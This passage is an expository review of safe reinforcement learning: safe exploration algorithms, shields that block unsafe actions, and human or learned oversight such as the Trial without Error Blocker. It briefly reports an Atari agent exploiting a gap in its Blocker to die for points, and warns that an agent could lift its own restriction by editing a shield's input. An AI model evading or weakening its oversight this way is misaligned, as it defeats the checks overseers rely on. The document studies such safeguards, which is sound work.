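The definition is circular, because today's safe set depends on tomorrow's. ST-SafeMDP avoids this by replacing tomorrow's set with a smaller one it can calculate now. It takes the latest lower bounds on safety, subtracts the most that safety could change by the time the agent returns, and keeps only the places that still count as safe.

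Wachi and colleagues tested the ST-SafeMDP algorithm in 100 simulations on a 20-by-20 grid whose safety changed over time. It never failed, while a version that ignored the changes failed in 36 runs. ST-SafeMDP also found 43% of the safe ground, compared with 28% for the other version. In a second simulation, they used images of one square kilometre near the Moon's south pole, where a rover had to stay in the light for about 15 days. ST-SafeMDP took no unsafe actions, compared with 17 for the version that ignored change, but it identified only 24% of the safe ground.

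On the ramp, the robot returns to a known safe speed by slowing down. Braking hard on an oily floor can cause the skid the operators are trying to avoid, so a speed is safe to test only if the robot can also brake safely from it. The operators should try gentle braking at each speed before going faster.

Wachi and colleagues say in a footnote that their work does not cover hazards that are either there or not, such as a cliff or a rock, or hazards that appear suddenly between one step and the next. Many old constraints exist because of hazards like these.

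### Testing whole policies

A robot's speed is one number, but the policy of a modern reinforcement learning agent may have millions. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ACTSAFE*, note that methods in the SafeOpt family have mostly worked on simple controllers with a few adjustable numbers. Their algorithm, ActSafe, keeps a safe set of policies instead of settings. It learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and keeps track of every version of the model that still fits the data. For each policy in the safe set, it calculates the highest average cost under any of those versions. A new policy $\pi$ joins the set if it is close enough to some policy $\pi'$ already there:

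$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\ \le\ d$$

$P_n(\pi')$ is that worst-case cost after $n$ rounds of practice, and $d$ is the cost limit. $D(\pi,\pi')$ is an upper estimate of how much the cost could rise because the new policy acts differently. The reasoning is the same as on the ramp, but uses the distance between policies instead of a difference in speed.

ActSafe first tries the safe policies about which it is most uncertain, because reducing that uncertainty lets it add other policies to the safe set. It starts maximising reward only later. Agents that pursue reward from the start may never enlarge the safe set enough to reach the best policy.

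The theorem guarantees that the average cost stays within the limit throughout this practice, though a single run may exceed it. In benchmark tasks with camera images, a practical version of ActSafe had significantly fewer violations than other methods. The theory assumes that the environment always responds to actions in the same way, so it has no counterpart to $L(t)$ that would make ActSafe's certificates expire. Anyone using ActSafe on an old constraint would have to add one.

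### Bridges with old weight limits

Suppose engineers found corroded steel in a concrete bridge years ago and banned vehicles over 12 tonnes. A contractor has since repaired it, but nobody is sure how much it can carry now. Traffic that obeys the limit shows only that the bridge can carry 12-tonne vehicles. Sending a 30-tonne lorry across would test whether it can carry more, but might destroy the bridge and kill the driver.

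Engineers can test a bridge's strength by loading it in stages. Before the test, they map the existing cracks and attach gauges to measure how far the deck sags and how much the steel and concrete stretch. They also calculate what the readings should be and write down stop criteria, the results that will end the test. They might stop if the sag grows faster than the load, a crack opens, or the deck doesn't return to its old level when unloaded. They then add weight a little at a time, wait for the readings to settle, and may take the weight off to see whether the deck springs back.

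In an invented example, the deck sags 0.2 mm for each tonne, and the engineers will stop if it sags 10% more than that rate predicts.

| Load (tonnes) | Predicted sag (mm) | Measured sag (mm) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Continue |
| 16 | 3.2 | 3.2 | Continue |
| 20 | 4.0 | 4.1 | Continue |
| 24 | 4.8 | 5.6 | Stop |

The bridge has now carried 20 tonnes without trouble, but the new limit should be lower. Moving lorries bounce, some drivers overload them, and the bridge will keep ageing. To allow 20 tonnes, the engineers have to test with more than 20, so the test brings the bridge closer to failure than legal traffic will.

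The stop criteria work if the bridge fails gradually. When a typical reinforced concrete beam bends too far, its steel bars start to stretch permanently. The cracks widen and the beam sags visibly, often well before it collapses. But a bridge can also fail suddenly, which engineers call brittle failure. A concrete beam with too little steel across its depth can fail in shear, when a diagonal crack runs through it near a support. A steel girder with a hidden fatigue crack can also break this way, especially in cold weather.

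Suppose the bridge in the example is brittle and will break at 23 tonnes. At 20 tonnes, the deck sags by 4.0 mm, as predicted, so the engineers see no reason to stop. They increase the load to 24 tonnes, and the bridge collapses.

The bridge's true safety margin is its strength minus the load, so it falls smoothly, by one tonne for each tonne added. SafeOpt could work with this margin if the engineers could measure it, but they don't know the bridge's strength, and the sag they can measure is the same for a bridge that will break at 23 tonnes as for one that will break at 60. Smaller steps wouldn't prevent the collapse. If the engineers added one tonne at a time, the bridge would break at 23 tonnes instead of 24.

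For a bridge that might be brittle, engineers need evidence other than its sag. They can calculate its shear strength from the drawings and from samples of the concrete. Sensors that pick up the sound of small cracks may reveal damage sooner than the sag does, but engineers first have to establish that bridges of this type make those sounds early enough. Temporary supports just below the deck can limit the harm by catching it if it breaks, but they give no warning.

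The ramp could also be brittle, meaning that the wheels grip normally up to a certain speed and then suddenly lose their grip. The operators can test this by running the robot on a tether over an oiled spare panel to see whether its wheels begin to slip before they lose grip completely.

### Where small steps fail

The clean-up command is all-or-nothing, so it has no equivalent of 0.6 m/s, and no record shows signs of strain beforehand. Engineers could sensibly back up one folder and run the command only on that folder to limit the possible damage. But a good result is weak evidence about the next folder. If engineers moved the tables to new storage one at a time, the first folder may be safe while the next still shares storage with live records.

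*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this. Once an agent has explored all the ground it can certify as safe, it can expand that ground only if data from inside it also reduce uncertainty about what lies outside. This requires some continuity in the environment, so that nearby situations have similar results. That is usually true of neighbouring speeds on a ramp but may not be true of neighbouring folders.

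The limit $L(t)$ works poorly when changes are sudden. If a leak could reduce the ramp's margin by 0.5 overnight, $L(t)$ for daily tests would have to be 0.5, and the lower bound of 0.5 at 0.5 m/s would permit no increase in speed. If the operators instead keep the limit at 0.02 a week, the calculation allows 0.98 m/s on a floor that may have become oily an hour ago. Another approach is to watch for signs of change and return to a safe fallback policy when one appears, but Li and colleagues warn that such a trigger may not go off reliably. A quick inspection of the floor before each test would help more, provided that it can detect a fresh leak.

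An unsafe region may also separate one safe region from another. Suppose the robot's load sways dangerously between 1.1 and 1.2 m/s but is steady again at 1.5. Small steps would take the robot to just below 1.1 m/s and no further, even on a dry floor. Sui and colleagues show that if an algorithm can learn the safety of each setting only to within some error, it can't certify any setting that permitted steps can't reach. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) states the same restriction for its own method. Yang and colleagues point out that exploring a separate safe region requires a fresh start inside it. On the ramp, the operators would need other evidence that 1.5 m/s is safe, and a way to reach that speed without passing slowly through the dangerous range, such as accelerating on level ground.

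The last difficulty is choosing the smoothness limits. If the operators assume the ramp's margin falls by 1 per m/s but it really falls by 2, the margin at 0.98 m/s could be −0.46, and the first supposedly safe step could end in a skid. If they assume 2 to be cautious, the first step goes only to 0.74 m/s.

The confidence intervals depend on similar choices. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) explains that SafeOpt's theory requires an upper bound on a mathematical measure of how complicated the safety function is. This bound is very hard to derive from what engineers normally know about a machine. As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had instead set the intervals' width by a rule of thumb, and so had lost the guarantee. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot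 Learning* (2026) also cites safety violations caused by wrong Gaussian process settings.

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm, LoSBO, that doesn't need that bound to stay safe. It still needs the limit on how fast safety changes between settings, but that limit has a physical meaning, so the ramp's operators can estimate it. They can drive the robot on an oiled spare panel and measure how much margin it loses per metre per second. They have no obvious way to measure the complexity of a function. In numerical experiments, LoSBO was safe and outperformed existing methods on several types of function.

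Too much caution about smoothness can also stop exploration. Yang and colleagues tested their method on a simple simulated object that an agent speeds up or slows down. The true smoothness constant was 1.73. The method found the whole safe zone in eight rounds with that value and in ten with 1.90. With 2.00, only about 16% above the true value, it stopped after two rounds and found 1.08% of the zone. The size of the initial safe area mattered as much. When the agent began with precise knowledge of a smaller area, it found less than 0.5% of the zone.

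Yang and colleagues advise starting with a value that is too high and lowering it until exploration makes progress, but never going below the true value. Operators who don't know the true value can't tell when they have gone below it, and on the ramp the first sign might be a skid. It is safer to lower the value only when new measurements support it, and to accept that the robot may stay slow if they don't.

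## Shields that loosen as evidence comes in

Testing in small steps is safe only if whoever plans the tests chooses each step well. A shield protects against bad choices, whatever the reason for them. It is a separate component that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces those it judges unsafe. Unlike a probe, it doesn't test for the hazard.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define a shield as a function:

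$$\text{shield}(h,d)=d'$$

Here $h$ is the history of states and choices so far, $d$ is the agent's new choice (one action, or probabilities for several), and $d'$ is the choice that takes effect. If the robot's controller outputs 1.5 m/s on the ramp, the shield might reduce it to 0.5 m/s. The function doesn't take the agent's policy as an input, so the same shield works for trained and untrained agents.

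A shield often has to act long before a slip becomes a skid. If it could always wait for the slip and still brake in time, a fast climb would be harmless, which would contradict premise 3.

### How an old hazard gets built in

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They calculate the shield before the agent starts, using a safety rule in formal logic and a simplified model of the environment, which must allow for everything the real environment might do. The calculation treats the environment as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move, so an action counts as safe only if the agent can still avoid every forbidden state afterwards. A car's shield therefore brakes while the car can still stop before the cliff.

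The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or correct the agent's choice afterwards. Either way, it interferes only when the model shows a danger.

This is a problem when the constraint is old. If engineers built the ramp's shield in the week of the accident, their model includes the oil, so the shield blocks every fast climb. The agent would have to climb fast to learn that the oil has gone, so with this shield it never finds out. An unshielded agent taking random actions would find out eventually, but it would risk a skid.

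Engineers could design the shield to accept a small risk instead of none, but Heck and colleagues prove that no such shield can be both safe and as permissive as possible. Suppose a robot is sent at random to one of two ramps, each half of the time. A fast climb on either ramp always ends in a skid, and the company accepts a skid on up to half of all trips, an unrealistically high limit that keeps the arithmetic simple. Going fast on only one ramp, whichever it is, meets the limit, but going fast on both does not. When the robot tries to go fast on the left ramp, the shield cannot determine what it would have done on the right. To guarantee the limit, the shield must therefore restrict speed on at least one ramp, which rules out the acceptable policy of going fast only on that ramp. Even with a perfect model, such a shield would still block some acceptable behavior.

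Heck and colleagues also build shields that permit more actions as they process more recorded histories. Their model of the environment stays the same, however, so the extra permission comes from further calculation and wouldn't mean that the oil had disappeared.

### A train that measures its own brakes

An adaptive shield leaves some quantities in its model open and uses measurements to narrow them down. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain this with a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. The controller commands an acceleration $u$, which is negative for braking and can go as low as $-B$. The train's actual acceleration is

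$$a=\theta u+\varphi$$

where $\theta$ is how strongly the train responds and $\varphi$ is a constant disturbance. Nobody knows either value, so the shield works with bounds: $\theta$ lies between $\theta_{\text{low}}$ and $\theta_{\text{high}}$, and $\varphi$ is at most $\varphi_{\text{high}}$. Full braking must then slow the train by at least $\theta_{\text{low}}B-\varphi_{\text{high}}$. The shield permits a command to speed up only if

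$$x+vT+\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}T^{2}+\frac{(v+a_{\max}T)^{2}}{2\,(\theta_{\text{low}}B-\varphi_{\text{high}})}\ \le\ e,\qquad a_{\max}=\theta_{\text{high}}u+\varphi_{\text{high}}$$

Here $x$ is the train's position, $v$ its speed, $T$ the longest time until the next command and $e$ the point it must not pass. The formula describes the case where the train speeds up as much as the bounds allow until the next command, then brakes as weakly as they allow. If the train would still stop without passing $e$, the shield allows the command. Otherwise, it brakes the train.

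In an invented example, a train is travelling at 20 m/s with $B=1$ m/s² and $T=1$ second, and its controller commands an acceleration of 0.5 m/s².

| | Before measuring | After measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on $\theta$ | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Upper bound on $\varphi$ (m/s²) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Guaranteed braking (m/s²) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Clear track needed to permit the command (m) | 561 | 287 |

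The shield becomes less restrictive as the bounds on $\theta$ and $\varphi$ tighten. Feng and colleagues prove in advance that the rule is safe for all values within the bounds, so a new measurement doesn't require a new proof. The shield only has to put the new numbers into the formula. They also prove that the shield always permits at least one action, and that tightening the bounds never makes a safe position unsafe.

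The measurements come from permitted driving. If the commanded acceleration rises by 0.5 m/s² and the measured acceleration rises by the same amount, $\theta$ is about 1. Sensor noise makes single readings unreliable, but averaging $n$ of them shrinks the margin for noise in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Each statistical update still has a small chance of producing a wrong bound. The shield adds up these chances and stops updating this way once the total reaches a fixed limit, such as one in a million.

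So measurements from gentle braking can show how well the train would brake in an emergency, as long as acceleration has a straight-line relation to the command. If the wheels locked under full braking on wet rails, these measurements might not reveal it, and the guaranteed braking rate would be wrong.

Feng and colleagues tested adaptive shields in simulation on three tasks, including one with trains on tracks of unknown slope. The table gives average rewards over three training runs. The fixed shield uses the same safety rule but never updates its bounds.

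| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

There were no crashes with either kind of shield. On the first track, the adaptive shield recovered more than half of the reward lost with the fixed one, and elsewhere it recovered most of it.

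The bridge task is the closest to checking an old hazard. A robot has to cross a river without knowing where the bridge is, and it can see the bridge only from nearby with its lamp on. It learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. With the fixed shield, it never learned to cross, because seeing the bridge didn't change what the shield allowed.

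The train shield's bounds on $\theta$ and $\varphi$ can only tighten, because Feng and colleagues assume that the true values stay constant during a run. If the brakes wore out, the shield would keep its old, favourable bounds. On varied tracks, the shield widens its bound on the slope as the train moves away from where the slope was measured, because the measurement becomes less informative. A shield for the ramp could widen its bounds over time, as TVSafeOpt does.

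### Learning the dangers during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that starts with less information. It has a list of each action's possible outcomes but not their probabilities. As the agent trains, the shield counts outcomes and estimates a range for each probability. The cautious version uses the worst value in the range, so if it estimates an action's chance of disaster at between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, it blocks the action.

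By default, the shield allows an action if the agent would then have at least a 95% chance of being able to stay safe for 100 steps. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest action and any that are almost as safe. The shield updates its estimates every 1,000 training episodes.

The length of the look-ahead affects safety. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that carries a small risk at each of 100 steps. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. No episodes were unsafe when the look-ahead was 100 steps.

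Brorholt and colleagues compared the learned shield with one calculated from the true probabilities, in five simulated environments with 100 runs each. In most environments, agents had about as many violations during training with either shield, but they explored much less with the learned one. In a task where an ant had to get round a predator, agents with the learned shield kept to a few narrow paths, while the agent with the true-probability shield moved more freely around its route. In another task, agents collected rewards near a gravity well. The final policies earned 8.27 on average with the learned shield, with 3.9% of episodes unsafe, and 19.86 with the true-probability shield, with 4.5% unsafe. Agents with no shield earned 30.35, but 99.2% of their episodes were unsafe.

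The agent explores less with the learned shield because the shield treats an action with no record much like one with a bad record. To compensate, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield and take a random action on 5% of its steps. When they restricted the random actions to those the shield allowed, the agent stopped trying anything new once it had an acceptable route. In two of the five environments, this kept it from finding better routes.

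Some of the evidence that loosens this shield therefore comes from crossing it. The violation counts include any harm from those random steps, so that harm was acceptable in these simulations. On the ramp, the same steps could mean climbing fast over fresh oil.

More caution didn't always make the final policy safer either, because the shield itself could cause the hot stove effect. In a collision-avoidance task, the agent found an imperfect route early. That route's record made it look safer than routes the agent had barely tried, so the cautious shield kept the agent on it, even though a safer route might have existed.

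### Inferring friction from movement

A shield for changing conditions also has to become stricter when they get worse. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, designed one for robots whose gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction change between episodes without notice. It predicts the robot's next state with

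$$\hat{s}_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

The functions $g_i$ come from earlier training on recorded runs and stay fixed. The shield keeps adjusting the coefficients $b_i$ to fit the robot's latest movements, so they reflect the current friction and the other hidden values.

Near a hazard, the shield predicts the result of several candidate actions and subtracts a safety margin that widens as its recent prediction errors grow. It then picks one of the safest candidates. If none looks safe, it takes the least dangerous, so its protection depends on at least one candidate being safe.

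In simulation, the hidden values ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 during training. The tests used values outside that range, between 0.15 and 2.5, and more obstacles. Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with a training method that discourages risky actions. The combination balanced reward and safety better than six competing methods, even though those methods received the true hidden values. Kwon and colleagues have not tested the shield on real robots, and they warn of false confidence if the recorded runs cover extreme conditions poorly. For the ramp, the recordings would have to include slippery floors.

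### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a policy that is safe but too cautious, which they call the prior. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent try something else as long as the prior could still take over in time. It permits a proposed action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^{t}\,Q(s_t,a_t)\ <\ d$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far, $d$ is the cost budget and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost if the agent takes this action and then follows the prior. It includes a penalty for uncertainty about how the environment works.

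Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has used 4 of it, and the discounted estimate for a new action is 7. The total is 11, so the prior takes over. If later data reduce the uncertainty and bring the estimate down to 5.5, the total is 9.5 and SOOPER permits the action. To gather such data, SOOPER rewards the agent for visiting uncertain states.

SOOPER stayed within its limits in all five simulated tasks that tested changes in the environment's dynamics. Wendl and colleagues also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. Over five training runs, it earned roughly twice the prior's reward and met the safety limit throughout.

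These results depend on the demanding assumption that, from any state, the prior causes no more harm than the best policy that meets the limit. On the ramp, the obvious prior is to drive at 0.5 m/s. This prior is safe from the foot of the ramp, but not if it takes over at 1.5 m/s and has to brake hard on oil. The prior can also be out of date, for example if the oil has moved to the loading bay. The limit is also a soft constraint, so it is poorly suited to harms that must never happen even once.

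### Trying it on the ramp and the clean-up command

Take the bend in the ramp from the simulation example, with a radius $r$ of 0.5 metres. If $\mu_{\text{low}}$ is a lower bound on the floor's friction coefficient, an adaptive shield can permit any speed up to

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{\mu_{\text{low}}\,g\,r}$$

| Lower bound on friction | Fastest permitted speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 0.051 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.99 |
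| 0.35 | 1.31 |
| 0.50 | 1.57 |

As with the digital twin, 10,000 climbs at 0.5 m/s show only that the floor has enough grip for 0.5 m/s, so the limit stays there. The shield can loosen only with a better bound on grip from another source, such as a friction meter or a sensor that detects tiny slips before the wheels lose traction.

The clean-up command suits an adaptive shield better. The shield can check the storage layout before each command, in case the layout has changed back, and allow the command only if the archive has its own storage. But the command might also start an undocumented routine that deletes linked records in another system. If running the command is the only way to discover this, the check will still show separate storage and the shield will allow the deletion.

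### Who may change the bounds

In Feng and colleagues' design, human experts write the safety model and prove it sound. The agent can decide when to use measurements and how many to average, but a separate part of the shield calculates the bounds, and the agent can't select measurements by their values. Otherwise, it could measure the brakes twenty times and keep only the best result. For the same reason, the shield never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle.

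This separation matters even if nobody intends to cheat. Training rewards the robot for fast climbs, so if its behaviour could influence the friction bound, training would reinforce any behaviour that raised the bound. A software agent needs a similar barrier, because if the shield's look-up reads a note the agent can edit, the agent can remove its own restriction by mistake.

A wrong update is usually worse than a wrong test because it affects every later action. Suppose the ramp is still oily and each fast climb has a 5% chance of ending in a skid. A mistaken test takes that risk once. A mistaken update to the shield lets the robot climb fast on all 50 of its daily trips, which gives a 92% chance of at least one skid on the first day. Nobody is likely to be standing by, because the shield now classes the climbs as safe. Any other robots that use the same shield will also be allowed to climb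 fast.

Reversing the update may also come too late. Suppose the shield allows a train to travel at 20 m/s when it is 300 metres from its stopping point. The shield's bound guarantees braking of 0.8 m/s², which would stop the train within 250 metres, but the bound is too high. If the brakes can manage only 0.4 m/s², the train needs 500 metres, and correcting the bound then won't stop the train in time. The ramp's operators should therefore check a new friction bound with a second instrument before the shield uses it, and raise the permitted speed in stages.

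## Trials under human supervision

A wrongly loosened shield is dangerous partly because nobody is watching when the robot acts on it. If the operators plan a fast climb as a trial, somebody can be there to permit or refuse it, interrupt it, or repair any damage afterwards.

Permission, interruption and repair each contradict premise 3, that crossing exposes someone or something to the harm. Permission helps only if the supervisor knows more than the agent and so refuses the crossings that would go wrong. Interruption takes time, so trouble has to become visible well before the harm occurs. Repair works only on damage that somebody can undo, such as deleted records that engineers can restore from a copy before anyone needs them.

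### Blocking an agent by hand

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a person could stop a reinforcement learning agent from making even one serious mistake while it learned. They used three Atari video games and defined a catastrophe in each. In Pong, a form of table tennis, it was the agent moving its paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird, it was the bird dying on the first level.

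One of the researchers watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe action and penalized the agent. The team then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it took over the supervision with the game running at normal speed.

Without human oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of three games: Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

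An early version of the Road Runner Blocker had failed. An agent can score more points by dying at the right moment on the first level, because it then replays part of an easy stretch. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The agent had found this gap in the Blocker through random exploration, not by planning to fool anyone, and the extra points reinforced the behavior. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, and the retrained version reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

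Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with the penalty but without anyone blocking their actions. These agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because they forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of making the forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3.

The Blocker never stops overseeing the agent, which protects against such lapses but is a drawback when the constraint is outdated. If the supervisor believes the ramp is still oily, they will block every fast climb, and a Blocker trained on those decisions will keep blocking fast climbs after the supervisor has left and the oil has gone. Somebody would have to notice that the oil had gone, relabel the examples and retrain the Blocker.

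### What the watching costs

The time a person spends watching is

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each such attempt. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

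Because of an old constraint, the robot has avoided fast climbs for forty weeks. It may never attempt one unprompted, so the operators should schedule a supervised trial, which takes a few minutes.

Later work on robots has tried to get more out of each intervention. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions* describes a scheme in which a classifier of unsafe states hands control to a policy learned from human demonstrations. The more recent *UniIntervene++* (2026) summarises several others. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger bases interventions on how unfamiliar and how risky the situation is. HIL-SERL saves the person's corrections as training data. RLIF treats the moment when a person steps in as a negative reward, so the correction itself doesn't have to be good. In general, the operator still has to watch, choose when to step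 in and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second program that learns alongside the robot, and keeps human takeover as a backup.

With RLIF, an operator who stops every fast climb out of habit would teach the robot that fast climbs are bad, whether or not the floor is dry.

### When the harm is faster than the supervisor

In the Atari experiments, a person could avert every catastrophe at the last moment. For example, the Pong paddle can turn back just before it enters the forbidden zone. But the decisive error in losing a point in Pong may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost. Saunders and colleagues expect their method to be more useful for harms that can be averted at the last moment. The method also requires an environment slow enough for a human to intervene.

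Suppose the bend in the ramp, which has a radius of 0.5 metres, is a quarter turn and therefore about 0.8 metres long. If a supervisor takes 0.8 seconds to react, the time per observation in Pong, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s will travel 1.2 metres before the supervisor presses the stop button. By then it will have either taken the bend or skidded. A supervisor can keep people off the ramp and pad the wall, but stopping the robot in time requires an automatic brake or a tether.

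Software is usually even faster. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which would have given a supervisor little time to recognise the command, work out what it affected and stop it. The supervisor has to decide whether to allow the clean-up command before the agent runs anything.

### Asking before acting

An agent can ask for advice in situations where it doesn't know what is safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how often it has to ask. In their model, the agent meets a situation $x_t$ in each round and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent never observes it. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all $T$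 rounds. The agent's regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and its own:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^{m}(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here $\pi^{m}$ is the mentor's policy.

Advice would be useless if it applied only to the exact situation in which the mentor gave it. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalization:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^{m}(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^{m}(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

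If the agent is in situation $x$ and follows the mentor's advice for $x'$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. For example, if the mentor approved a speed for a 20 kg load, that speed should be nearly as safe for 21 kg.

Even with this assumption, an agent can't in general stop asking the mentor questions and stay safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose share of rounds spent asking shrinks toward zero, and for a long enough run, there is an environment in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe.

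The proof uses an example in which each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help identify the safe action in any other section. The wrong action carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section.

Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and an $L$ of 1. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, so it chooses wrongly in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong choice has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the average is 1 in 40,000. Over all the rounds, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

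### How the questions can become rarer

The mentor's choices in that environment follow no pattern. When a mentor's choices do follow one, and the agent knows which kinds of pattern are possible, the agent can learn to predict them. Plaut and colleagues require the mentor's policy to come from a known family that is simple enough to learn by either of two standard measures, the VC dimension or the Littlestone dimension. When they use the VC dimension, they also assume that the situations don't concentrate too heavily in one small region.

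Their algorithm gives a weight to each policy the mentor might be following. In a small random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. In the remaining rounds, it does the following:

1. It picks a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and sees which action that policy proposes.
2. It looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action.
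3. If it finds one, it takes the action. Otherwise, it asks.

The weights make mistakes rare, and the search for a similar case limits the harm from each one, because under local generalization an action that the mentor chose in nearly the same situation adds little risk. As the planned number of rounds grows, both the total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds spent asking the mentor fall towards zero.

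The share of rounds in which the agent asks a question may fall very slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on this share shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $n$ is the number of quantities that describe a situation. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds when $n = 1$ and about four trillion times as many when $n = 10$. These are worst-case bounds, and an agent may need far fewer questions in practice.

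That algorithm only avoids catastrophe, but a useful agent also has to get its work done. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to agents that earn rewards in a world where actions can have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent afterwards. Their "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, poses the same dilemma as the ramp. Under assumptions similar to the earlier ones, the average reward of an agent with a mentor approaches or exceeds the mentor's, while the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help approaches zero.

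The guarantee depends on judging similarity well. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped for spots over 3 mm, size alone would be a misleading measure of similarity. Folder names could likewise mislead the agent that has the clean-up command. Two folders with almost identical names may be on different storage, so the agent should compare where they are stored.

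### When the mentor still obeys the old rule

Suppose the mentor also climbs the ramp at 0.5 m/s because nobody has told them that the oil is gone. The robot's regret is measured against this mentor, so it has no regret even if it climbs slowly forever. The robot learns to match the mentor, and neither of them discovers that the hazard has disappeared.

The algorithm also has little reason to ask about the ramp again, since the robot knows few places better. It would ask only at random, and because the model treats the mentor's policy as fixed, the answer would never change. The operators could add the date to the description of each situation, so that advice from forty weeks ago would count as distant. The agent would then keep asking, because every new month would be unfamiliar. This would remove the guarantee that the questions die out, but that is probably worth accepting where hazards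 change.

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that never stops trying everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated. They also designed an agent called Mentee that can do better than its mentor. It keeps two sets of beliefs, one about how the world works and one about how the mentor behaves. The more it expects to learn from letting the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. The rest of the time, it chooses the actions it expects to earn the most reward. Its initial beliefs leave only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over control falls to zero, and in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor.

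Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with traps that gave a large negative reward forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 6.7% of steps. It earned more reward than the mentor and three other agents, which explored on their own until they fell into traps.

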